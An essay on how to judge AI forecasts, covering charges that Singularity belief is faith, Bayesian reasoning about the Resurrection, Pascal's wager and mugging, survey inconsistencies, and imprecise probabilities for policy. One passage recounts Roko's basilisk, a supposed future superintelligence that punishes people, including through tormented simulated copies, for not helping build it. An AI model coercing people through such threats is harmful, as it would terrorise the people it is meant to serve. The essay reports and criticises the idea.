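The cosmic curve is also poor evidence. Much of the data came from Modis, the physicist who misjudged the growth of internet use, and he thinks the same history fits an S-curve. Anyone who lists the great events of history also tends to know more about recent ones, so the gaps between listed events will shrink towards the present, whichever century the list was written in. Henry Adams, for example, concluded in 1909 that thought was accelerating towards infinity, decades before anyone built an electronic computer.

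### The argument that believers have only faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello make the most systematic attempt to show that belief in the Singularity lacks grounds, in another chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*. They conclude that believers are fideists, people whose belief rests on faith rather than argument or evidence. They do not say that the Singularity won't happen.

They start with a class of events that are weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if it would lead rational people to change their beliefs and behaviour significantly. Their main examples are the miracles of Christianity, such as the Resurrection. They also put the Singularity in this class, though they don't claim it is supernatural. They define it as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people.

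There are three possible bases for believing in such an event. An empiricist relies on what people have directly perceived. A rationalist needs a logically valid argument in which every premise is at least probable. A fideist believes even though every available argument has at least one premise that is no more likely to be true than false. The scale for grading premises comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm and rises from "counterbalanced" (as likely false as true) through "probable", "beyond reasonable doubt" and "evident" to "certain".

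Nobody has perceived a superintelligent machine, so belief in one can't rest on observation and needs an argument. "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" treats Good's argument as the main one and uses Chalmers's three-step version. The logic is valid, so the paper examines the premises. It concentrates on the first, that people will create human-level AI, and then considers lower levels of intelligence.

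Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors say the premise isn't certain, because one can consistently suppose that human brains do something no ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have described imaginary machines that finish infinitely many steps, and if brains were like that, ordinary computers could never match them. Bringsjord had co-written a book defending such a view of the mind, so they don't think the premise is beyond reasonable doubt either. They also say it isn't evident, because in 2012 a sharp toddler made "a mockery" of any machine's conversation, and no computer could write the simple programs that students write in introductory classes, given only a mathematical description of what the program should compute. Finally, they doubt that the premise is even probable, because machines still couldn't program as well as a mediocre novice more than two thousand years after Aristotle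 began to formalise reasoning. They concede that this "isn't much of an argument".

So they add another requirement, that anyone who claims machines will surpass human intelligence ought to know what the difference would be. They searched the literature for an account of it and found none. In their view, greater speed isn't enough, because we wouldn't be very impressed by aliens who played perfect chess by running a known method on faster hardware.

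### Vinge, Anissimov and the sea wall

Vinge replied that pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics. Scientists combine reasoning with observations designed to rule out as much as possible, and when planners can't do that, they consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He thought the programming task sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. To illustrate the difference between human and superhuman intelligence, he described a machine that can pass for human in conversation but runs much faster. He had called this "weak superhumanity" because he expected superintelligence to involve more than that.

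Speed matters more than the chess example suggests. A machine that thought no better than a good chemist but did a century of chemistry in a year would meet most definitions of transformative AI. People can also often tell that one thing surpasses another without knowing why, as when a spectator judges which of two chess players is stronger by counting their wins.

Michael Anissimov, the other respondent, saw no reason to believe the claim that brains exceed ordinary computers. He suspected that it began as a feeling that humans are special, and that the arguments for it came afterwards. This doesn't refute the first step of the argument, which needs only the mere possibility that brains are different, but that possibility can't show that a premise is improbable. It is also hard to see what could confirm that brains exceed ordinary computers, because a person produces only a finite number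 of answers in a lifetime, and a computer could in principle give any finite list of answers.

"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" (2012) treated AI's failure at simple programming as evidence against human-level AI. AI now solves introductory programming exercises easily, and the best public models complete about half of the software tasks in METR's tests that take a skilled person 27 hours. If the earlier failure counted against human-level AI, this success has to count in its favour. Some people who believed in the Singularity in 2012 may well have had poor reasons, so this doesn't vindicate all of them, but it does show that a judgement of fideism can become outdated as the evidence changes.

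A deeper problem is that the test classifies beliefs, while forecasters report probabilities. Suppose Eva gives each of the three premises a 60% chance, assuming the ones before it. Every premise is probable, so under the test she can believe in the Singularity as a rationalist, even though the three together have only a 22% chance. Felix gives the first premise 40% and each of the other two 90%, which makes 32% for all three. He is more confident than Eva, and his numbers may be better supported, but if he believes in the Singularity he is a fideist, because one of his premises is below even odds. At 32%, though, he would probably say that the Singularity has about a one in three chance, not that he believes in it, and the test has no category for that answer.

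Ordinary planning shows why such a category is necessary. Suppose a coastal town is considering a wall against the kind of flood that comes once in 200 years. The chance of at least one such flood during the wall's fifty-year life is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22%. The flood would be serious, but it may be decades away, and perhaps nobody alive has seen one. A councillor who declared that it was coming would be going beyond the evidence, but nobody would accuse the council of acting on faith if it built the wall. AI forecasters have no equivalent of the council's flood records, which makes their probabilities less reliable but doesn't make them articles of faith.

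The paper argues for a still stricter standard, that anyone who believes in an event of this class should have a proof from certain premises. Its examples of temporally removed events include the First World War. That war was weighty, and almost nobody now alive saw it, but historians know about it from documents, which never amount to a proof.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Charlie Stross* made a simpler objection. The paper admits there are arguments for the Singularity and sets out to debunk them, but someone who offers arguments, even bad ones, isn't a fideist in the usual sense. A fideist such as Kierkegaard thinks arguments are irrelevant. The word does seem to fit someone who says the Singularity is certain and how it happens is unimportant, but it doesn't fit Carlsmith, who published six premises with a probability for each and left readers to dispute them.

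### A 97% chance of the Resurrection

Publishing probabilities doesn't guarantee good grounds for them either. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky compared Bayes' theorem to a law of thermodynamics for thinking. Believers in much older doctrines have used the theorem too. Christianity Today reports that the Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne told a conference at Yale that the probability of Jesus's resurrection was 97%.

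Swinburne's calculation in *The Resurrection of God Incarnate* (2003) needs four numbers, as *Richard Swinburne, and the Chalcedonian Divinity of Jesus* (2009) explains. He gives the existence of God a probability of 1/2, based on general arguments such as the orderliness of the universe. If there is a God, he puts the chance that God would become human at 1/2. In *The Probability of the Resurrection of Jesus* (2014), he explains that God would do so to share our suffering, atone for our sins and teach us. Multiplying the two numbers gives a prior of 1/4.

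The evidence is the record of how Jesus lived and taught, together with the testimony that he rose from the dead. Swinburne puts the chance of evidence like this at 1/10 if God did become human and at 1/1000 if not. The probability that God became human, given the evidence, is then

(1/10 × 1/4) ÷ (1/10 × 1/4 + 1/1000 × 3/4) = 0.025 ÷ 0.02575 = 97%

The arithmetic is correct. But the likelihood ratio is 100, so a reader who starts at 1/10,000 instead of 1/4 ends at about 1%. Changing the 1/1000 matters as well:

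| Prior | Chance of the evidence if the claim is false: 1/1000 | 1/100 | 1/20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 97% | 77% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 1/10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also titled *The Resurrection of God Incarnate*, points out that Swinburne never discusses the 1/1000 in depth. His stated reason for it is that God would not deceive us by arranging such evidence around someone who wasn't God. That reason applies only if God exists. Swinburne's 3/4 chance that God did not become human consists of a 1/2 chance that there is no God and a 1/4 chance that God exists but did not become human. His reason therefore doesn't apply to two-thirds of the cases that the 1/1000 has to cover. For those cases, we would need to know how often people come to believe such things about a dead teacher without a miracle, which historians of religion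 could at least try to estimate.

Godfrey (2017), in *How Bayes' Theorem Proves the Resurrection (Gullotta on Carrier once more)*, quotes a reviewer, Daniel Gullotta, who questions whether the method can be any good when Swinburne used it to argue that Jesus rose from the dead and the historian Richard Carrier used it to argue that Jesus never existed. These opposite results don't discredit Bayes' theorem, which guarantees only that the answer follows from the inputs, just as valid logic reaches opposite conclusions from opposite premises. A forecaster who starts with a prior of 1/4 for transformative AI and assigns the latest model a likelihood ratio of 100 will get 97%, as Swinburne did for the resurrection. Until somebody examines the two inputs, the forecaster has shown no more than Swinburne did.

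### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In a footnote, Bringsjord and colleagues mention people who choose to believe although the evidence is evenly balanced, because the cost of wrongly disbelieving is infinite. They are thinking of the wager that the mathematician Blaise Pascal proposed in the seventeenth century. If God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and if not, they lose only some worldly pleasures. With a probability p that God exists, the expected value of believing is

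p × ∞ − (1 − p) × (a finite cost) = ∞

for any p above zero. Critics have found the wager too powerful. It works equally well for a rival god who rewards only people who reject Pascal's, and the theorem gives no way to choose between two infinite values. It even recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to believe, since half of infinity is still infinity.

Yudkowsky described a version of Pascal's wager without infinities, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for £5 and says that otherwise he will use magical powers to kill 10^50 people. He is almost certainly lying, but if you give his story even a 1 in 10^30 chance of being true, the expected number of deaths is 10^20, or about ten billion times the population of the world, so it seems you should pay. Lowering your credence doesn't help, because he can name a larger number. Robin Hanson replied that credence should fall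 as the number rises. Very few people can ever decide the fate of 10^50 others, so the chance that you are one of them should be something like 1 in 10^50, which offsets the size of the threat. MacAskill reasoned similarly when he assigned a tiny prior to the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live.

The best-known religious episode in the AI risk community combines Pascal's wager with a threat. In 2010 Roko, a user of the LessWrong forum, suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them. On this reasoning, hearing of the idea puts a person in danger. Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers psychological damage. The anthropologist Beth Singler argues in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*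 that the idea draws on older religious arguments, and finds it ironic that the story upset a community devoted to perfecting human reason and openly scornful of religion. The rival-gods objection to Pascal's wager also applies here, since a different machine might punish the people who hurried its creation.

Many of the disputed forecasts about AI give probabilities of 1% or 10%. It is therefore unfair to dismiss all concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging, as critics sometimes do, because that argument depends on multiplying an astronomical stake by a tiny probability. Most people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than 10%. A 10% chance that everyone alive will die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. If the true chance were a hundred times smaller, there would still be 8 million expected deaths.

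Somebody can defend the same research programme by saying that it would be worth funding even at odds of one in a trillion, because trillions of trillions of people may live in the future. That argument has the form of Pascal's mugging, even if the person making it believes the risk is 10%. A mugger could also claim that his story has a 10% chance of being true, so anyone who accuses a forecaster of Pascal's mugging has to check whether the 10% has any support.

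### Prophets and receding dates

One complaint about believers' conduct is that they defer to authority. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of extinction from AI, signed by many leading researchers. Within two weeks the United Nations Secretary-General cited the judgement of "scientists and experts" in support of global rules. Fisher and Severini object that this hid deep divisions among experts, many of which have little to do with technical knowledge. Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent signatory, has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed".

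Fisher and Severini find a less obvious kind of deference in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on surveys of experts for his dates. But only 31% of the people invited to the main survey answered, and about 68% of the respondents had attended the pollsters' own conferences. If those respondents had taken their expectations from Kurzweil and Vinge, the survey averages would have reflected the same prophecy. Fisher and Severini don't show that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason to ask respondents how they reached their dates as well as what the dates are.

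The other familiar sign is that the predicted event keeps being postponed. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) observe that general AI always seems to lie in the future, and conclude that one can view AI as a millenarian project, like the movements that await the Second Coming. The American preacher William Miller predicted that Christ would return by March 1844. When that date passed, his followers settled on 22 October, and when that passed too, some decided the event had taken place in heaven.

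A forecaster can keep moving a predicted date back in good faith. Suppose Grace says every year that human-level AI has an even chance of arriving within the next twenty years. She should say this if she thinks the chance is 3.4% each year, since 0.966^20 is about one half. Her view can still be tested. If she is right, the chance of sixty years passing without human-level AI is 0.5³, or one in eight. If the true rate were 0.5% a year, that chance would be 74%. Sixty years without it would therefore favour the lower rate by about 6 to 1. Grace should then shift towards that rate, and she would resemble Miller's followers only if she never did.

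Recent AI forecasts, including Cotra's, have mostly moved to earlier dates. That can also be a symptom of enthusiasm, so the reason for a change matters more than its direction. Kokotajlo's group published the inputs it had changed, so readers could reject any of them and recalculate the date.

Changing the definition so that the event has already happened most resembles the Millerites' last step. Sam Altman's remark that we are "in the singularity" arguably did this. Sceptics do something similar when they redefine AI's achievements as trivial. Vinge complained that people do this only after machines have passed a milestone, but Bringsjord and colleagues did it in advance, writing that machines able to steer every vehicle on the planet at once would be doing something "rather trivial".

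Pressure on doubters is harder to document. The ban on discussing Roko's idea looks bad, but it was one decision on one forum, and it silenced people who took the idea seriously as well as people who didn't. Sects don't usually circulate disagreements like those over Carlsmith's estimate. He published the superforecasters' far lower estimate alongside his own, and Soares told him publicly that his own was much too low.

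### What a resemblance is worth

None of these similarities shows that a forecast is false. Giving sight to the blind is a miracle in the Gospels, and surgeons now do it for people blinded by cataracts. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares the predictions of evangelical Christians, climate scientists and AI researchers, and suggests that religious narratives have led Toby Ord to put too much weight on AI relative to climate change. The comparison could equally be a reason to distrust objections based on a forecast's content, since climate scientists' well-founded warnings of floods, fires and famine resemble biblical prophecy as much as anything in Kurzweil does.

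A resemblance to religion is a reason not to count enthusiasm as evidence. Suppose Hugo gives transformative AI by 2040 a 10% chance. He then meets many clever people who are sure it is coming, and thinks their confidence would be three times as likely if they were right as if they were wrong. His odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, or 25%. Later he learns that the promise of immortality has attracted confident believers in every century, and decides that these people would have been just as sure if they were wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and he should return to 10%. He has no reason to go lower, because what he learned removed evidence for the technology but added none against it.

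The same discount applies to people who are sure that nothing much will happen. The feeling that the future will be much like the present comes naturally, and it comforts people at least as well as Kurzweil's promises do. Fisher and Severini show that sceptics, too, depend on beliefs that nobody can prove, such as that intelligence must be biological or that all growth must follow an S-curve. Someone who gives human-level AI a one in a million chance this century because the idea "sounds religious" is treating a resemblance as if it were an argument.

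People in the debate can also use the word "religious" to attack each other's views. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI in which he warned against "doomerism", meaning the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), he thought this had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in exaggerated language. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was attacking anyone who spoke too plainly or said things that might seem weird. He called this "asymmetric bothsidesism", an attempt to look moderate by scolding the people who were more worried.

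Amodei had a reasonable point about inevitability. Treating doom as inevitable is as much a mistake as treating the Singularity that way. But tone is a poor guide to who is making that mistake. His own essay uses religious-sounding language when it describes the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Mowshowitz's complaint is fair to the extent that Amodei criticised how people sounded instead of naming a claim and showing what was wrong with it. But that doesn't mean the people Amodei criticised had good evidence.

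A forecast's content is the easiest thing to check and the least informative. One can remove the immortality and the godlike minds and see whether the date or the probability changes. METR's projection for month-long tasks stays the same without them, but Kurzweil's cosmic curve no longer has a reason to continue. Checking the grounds takes more work, but anyone can do it if the forecaster has published the premises and the numbers, as Swinburne did. Conduct can be checked only in part. Old forecasts show whether a person changed a date for a stated reason or quietly changed what the date referred to, but not how many colleagues kept their doubts private.

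## Are the numbers reliable enough to guide decisions?

Forecasters can publish every premise and number, as Swinburne and Carlsmith did, and still produce estimates too unreliable to act on. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is true of estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They don't mind if academics make such forecasts or companies use them, but they think governments should not use them.

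Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because nobody has to bet. But a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly burdens people who may think the danger is imaginary. On this view, officials must be able to explain the probability they act on, and they can only get that explanation from the forecaster.

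### Where an explanation could come from

A forecaster might base a probability on a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they use for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class, so AI is an extreme case of a common problem.

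A good theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases to count. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes can say he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a burglar that night because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how the frequency falls with size, so they can estimate how often a catastrophic one occurs. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Models like Cotra's depend on much shakier assumptions about brains, and they don't address loss of control at all.

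Without other grounds for an estimate, forecasters rely on their own judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it barely above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the participants' written reasons as the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a guess gains authority when someone expresses it as a number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure that most people would find terrifying in any other context. They think experts are turning vague fears into numbers, which politicians then turn back into vague feelings.

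### Could a track record make up for it?

We often trust people who can't explain their judgement but are usually right. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record can justify the same trust in forecasts of extinction, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and partly because mistakes about rare events barely change ordinary forecasting scores.

One calculation compares two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never goes below 1%. Each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. G therefore misreports only about one probability in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would get the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more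 heavily, it would take about a hundred million.

The numbers are this large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough with the Brier score. Gross overestimates are much easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but her forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that (0.99^300). The evidence would then favour a rival's forecast of one in a million over hers by about 20 to 1.

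Somebody would have to write those 300 questions, and a good record of forecasting freak storms and bank failures might not carry over to AI. The lack of comparable cases is therefore a more serious problem than the event's rarity.

### Two replies

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", but "negligible" is itself a vague estimate. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* gives a well-known example of the harm such words can do. In 1961 an adviser wrote that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. He later said he had meant 25%, but President Kennedy thought he meant better odds.

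Hickman also values being able to watch a forecast change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February it was 70%, though some newspapers were still saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example makes forecasting look good, but it doesn't show that anyone's probability of extinction responds to the right evidence, because the Ukraine forecasters could follow troop movements and learned the outcome within weeks.

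A mistake in one of her own examples gives her argument some accidental support. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person thinks such an attack is 1% likely. But a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk is one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. Anyone can find this error because the beliefs are written as numbers. Nobody could have noticed a problem if the person had called the risk "negligible" and said that a big cyberattack would make them "somewhat worried".

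Aryeh Englander raised a different objection in a comment under the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate. He agreed that governments should look for policies that do some good even if the risk is tiny, but thought those policies should also do some good if the risk is large.

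I think Englander is right, and the burden of proof doesn't rescue them.

Opponents of restrictions can fairly say that people who want to restrict others must give reasons, and that without good reasons a government should leave developers alone. But the claim that restrictions would increase the risk is a forecast and needs support like any other. The argument from legitimacy also applies to permitting a dangerous technology, since a government that does so imposes a risk on people who reasonably reject the low estimates.

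### Sixty-nine years between two questions

Surveys seem more reliable than one person's guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports the results of a large survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. Respondents gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for an even chance that all labour would be automated.

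Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could do every job. If the first answer is right, full automation should therefore become possible by 2047, but the second answer puts it 69 years later. A person who held both views would be incoherent, like Anna with her three bets.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. Some respondents may have understood it that way, although the survey told them to consider what was feasible and ignore adoption. Even as an estimate of adoption, 69 years is long. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive with electricity, and machines that are better than people at everything could speed up adoption because they would also be better at installing machines.

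More likely, the two phrases make respondents imagine different things. "Every task" may suggest a list of tests, while "full automation of labour" suggests a world without nurses or plumbers. A government deciding whether to prepare for such machines before 2050 could cite the same survey for either answer. Smaller wording changes that keep the same definition can also move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

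Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for AI outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. Comparing answers to the same question removes most of the effect of wording, so the direction of change is better evidence than either date. But the 48-year shift in the full automation median in one year also suggests that many respondents didn't hold the earlier date firmly.

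### Using a range

An imprecise probability is a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, used when the evidence doesn't single out one number. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who says the chance of rain tomorrow is "0.50496847". Most people would find that silly. Clifton argues that anyone who agrees has already accepted some imprecision, and that the remaining question is how imprecise each belief should be.

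Anthony DiGiovanni thinks probabilities should sometimes be very imprecise. In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), he considers whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might hold back only the careful companies. Someone who has thought hard about this may be unable to say that either effect is more likely, and may also deny that they are equally likely.

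A person who thinks the two effects are exactly equally likely should favour a pause once she learns that one more sensible expert supports it. DiGiovanni's undecided person can take that expert into account and remain undecided. DiGiovanni represents her beliefs as a set of probability distributions, each based on a different reasonable way of weighing the evidence. She updates every distribution on new evidence, but some may still imply that a pause would help and others that it wouldn't.

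DiGiovanni argues that the range should widen steadily as events become less precedented. Intuitions are only as reliable as whatever produces them, and people get almost no feedback on their forecasts of superintelligence. The Violet Hour makes a related point in *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, using poker as an example. A player who knows the game does better by calculating the odds of each hand, but someone who has never heard of card games should first find out what is going on.

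The ends of a range are arbitrary too. If nobody can justify an estimate of 1%, it is hard to see how anyone could justify 0.1% and 10% as the ends of a range. DiGiovanni concedes this, and replies that having to make some arbitrary choices is no reason to make all of them arbitrarily. That seems fair, but a critic can still ask where the 0.1% came from, just as Narayanan and Kapoor ask where the 1% came from.

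### When a range is enough

Whether the width of a range matters depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss L and has probability p. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the loss, either by making the catastrophe less likely or by making it less severe. The expected saving is p × r × L, so the precaution is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ (r × L)

If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and each precaution would remove a tenth of the expected loss, then r × L is $10 trillion. The threshold probability is 0.05% for a programme of testing AI systems that costs $5 billion, and 1% for a restriction on development that costs $100 billion.

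| Probability of catastrophe | Expected saving | Net benefit of the $5 billion programme | Net benefit of the $100 billion restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $5 billion | −$90 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $95 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $1,000 billion | $995 billion | $900 billion |

If p is between 0.1% and 10%, the testing programme is worth funding at any value in that range, so people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 can agree to fund it. The range doesn't settle whether to impose the restriction, because the threshold for imposing it is 1%, which falls within the range.

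The case for the testing programme looks weaker once r is uncertain. If the programme might remove only a hundredth of the loss, its threshold could be as high as 0.5%, which is also inside the range. And if a restriction would backfire, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, r is negative, so no probability of catastrophe can justify the restriction, and a higher p would make it worse. Much of their disagreement with people who want to restrict AI is therefore about r, and better estimates of extinction risk wouldn't resolve it.

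The threshold also depends on L. Someone who counts all the people who might live in the future can make L so large that the threshold falls almost to zero, which brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging.

### But something has to be chosen

The usual objection to ranges is that an official must either impose the $100 billion restriction or not. She acts as though p were above 1% if she imposes it and below 1% if she doesn't, so she might as well state her best single estimate.

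DiGiovanni replies that a choice needn't reveal a belief. His rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. In the first version of the example, this rules out skipping the $5 billion programme but allows either decision about the restriction. The official can then choose for other reasons, such as a duty not to limit people's freedom without strong grounds, or a duty not to expose them to dangers they haven't accepted. Narayanan and Kapoor's burden of proof works well as a reason of the first kind. A government can apply it when the evidence can't settle the question, and the risk doesn't have to be low.

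A defender of single numbers can still ask the official how much weight she gives to each end of her range. Suppose p is either 0.1% or 10%. The restriction is worthwhile if she gives the higher figure more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right, since the average is then above 1%. Many people would find this easier to judge than p itself. DiGiovanni answers that the weights may be as indeterminate as the original probability, and that choosing some anyway would hide this. He is right that the weights need support, but the official can at least see from the calculation what she would have to believe to reject the restriction.

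Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He uses a pair of bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with an exact probability will accept at least one of them, because the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But someone whose probability for the event ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet in turn and miss the guaranteed $5. The natural reply is that she should consider the bets together. Taking both beats refusing both under every probability in her range, so maximality would then forbid refusing both. A government that considers each precaution separately could still make this mistake.

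In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), Gregory Lewis proposes a compromise in which forecasters give an exact estimate and say how much it might change with more work, for example "a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan this year, but another five hours' work would probably shift it by 6 points". Rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of one-sixth into every later calculation that uses it. Lewis cites evidence that rounding forecasts into seven broad categories makes even mediocre forecasters less accurate. He would use the unrounded number for decisions.

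DiGiovanni accepts that precision helps in geopolitics, but doubts that anyone knows how much of that benefit carries over to forecasts about superintelligence. Lewis's advice is the more practical of the two when people can say what would change their estimate. Following it also needn't damage an official's credibility. According to AI Impacts' summary of *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that people who see the uncertainty stated in figures become less confident in the number but don't lose trust in its source.

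### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wants policymakers who ask experts for the probability of a catastrophe to also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

He explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Belief measures the evidence in favour, Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against from 1, and the gap between them measures ignorance.

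The same probability can describe very different states of knowledge. An expert who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with a weight of 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 against and none for ignorance. Or she might have weights of only 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with the remaining 0.996 for ignorance. Lohn divides the weight for catastrophe by the sum of the weights for and against, which gives 25% in both cases. But in the second case, another 0.001 of evidence for catastrophe would raise the probability to 40%. Lewis describes such an estimate as having little resilience, and a minister would want to know how easily it could change.

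The method is less helpful for deciding what to do. In the second case, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. If we treat these as the ends of a range, which Lohn warns is not always correct, they justify the $5 billion programme but leave nearly every more expensive precaution undecided. Lohn says high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy, but it can also come from knowing very little, so a government that responded to Plausibility alone would prioritise spending on the dangers it had studied least.

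Combining experts' estimates is also difficult because the result depends on how they assign the rest of their belief. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% Belief to catastrophe. If they leave the rest unassigned because they don't know, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they assign the rest to safety, it is 3% or 4%, depending on which standard rule the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results.

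His method also keeps much of probability theory. The weights must add up to 1, analysts multiply them when combining independent experts, and Belief and Plausibility both equal the probability when there is no ignorance. The weights still come from experts' judgement, so Narayanan and Kapoor could ask for a justification of the weights as well.

### Planning for scenarios

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which futures to prepare for, and to spend less time debating exact probabilities. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, its consequences would be enormous and a response would take years to organise.

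Some preparations are useful on almost any timeline. Officials who can evaluate AI systems, for example, will be valuable whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only if it arrives soon, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to say so openly and review those policies as evidence comes in. They also argue that security measures should start when a dangerous ability first appears in a laboratory, while help for workers can wait until effects on jobs are visible, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it.

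They suggest that planners revise any scenario that assumes a long wait if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if they automate more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be met soon. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, its 27-hour time horizon would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in under six months. But that horizon is based on a 50% success rate, and the trigger doesn't specify a rate. Planners would have to choose one now to avoid disputes over whether it has been met.

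Even then, Sarma and colleagues don't want the response to be automatic. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy barely changed. They think people can't specify in advance what a milestone will mean or how best to respond. This is sensible, though a trigger that only starts a discussion is easy to ignore. A government could commit to holding a review within a fixed time after the trigger, and leave open what the review decides.

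Scenario planning depends on probability in several places. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy, because a minister can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether her policy would alter it. The answers are probabilities, and she needs them to estimate r. A trigger works only if the evidence is more likely in some scenarios than in others, meaning that its likelihood ratio differs from 1. Planners also can't prepare for everything that would be consequential and demanding, so they leave out events they think too improbable, such as an alien landing.

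## What separates a well-grounded forecast from speculation?

Eight features can justify trusting one forecast more than another. The outcome and date are clear enough for people to agree later on whether the forecast came true. Readers can trace the probability to stated inputs, and those inputs rest on measurement. The forecaster shows how much the probability changes when the assumptions do. The forecast implies a prediction about the next few years that could prove wrong, and the method behind it has done well on comparable questions. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster revises the probability by a rule that can raise or lower it. Finally, people who disagree, and who gain nothing from the answer, have examined the forecast.

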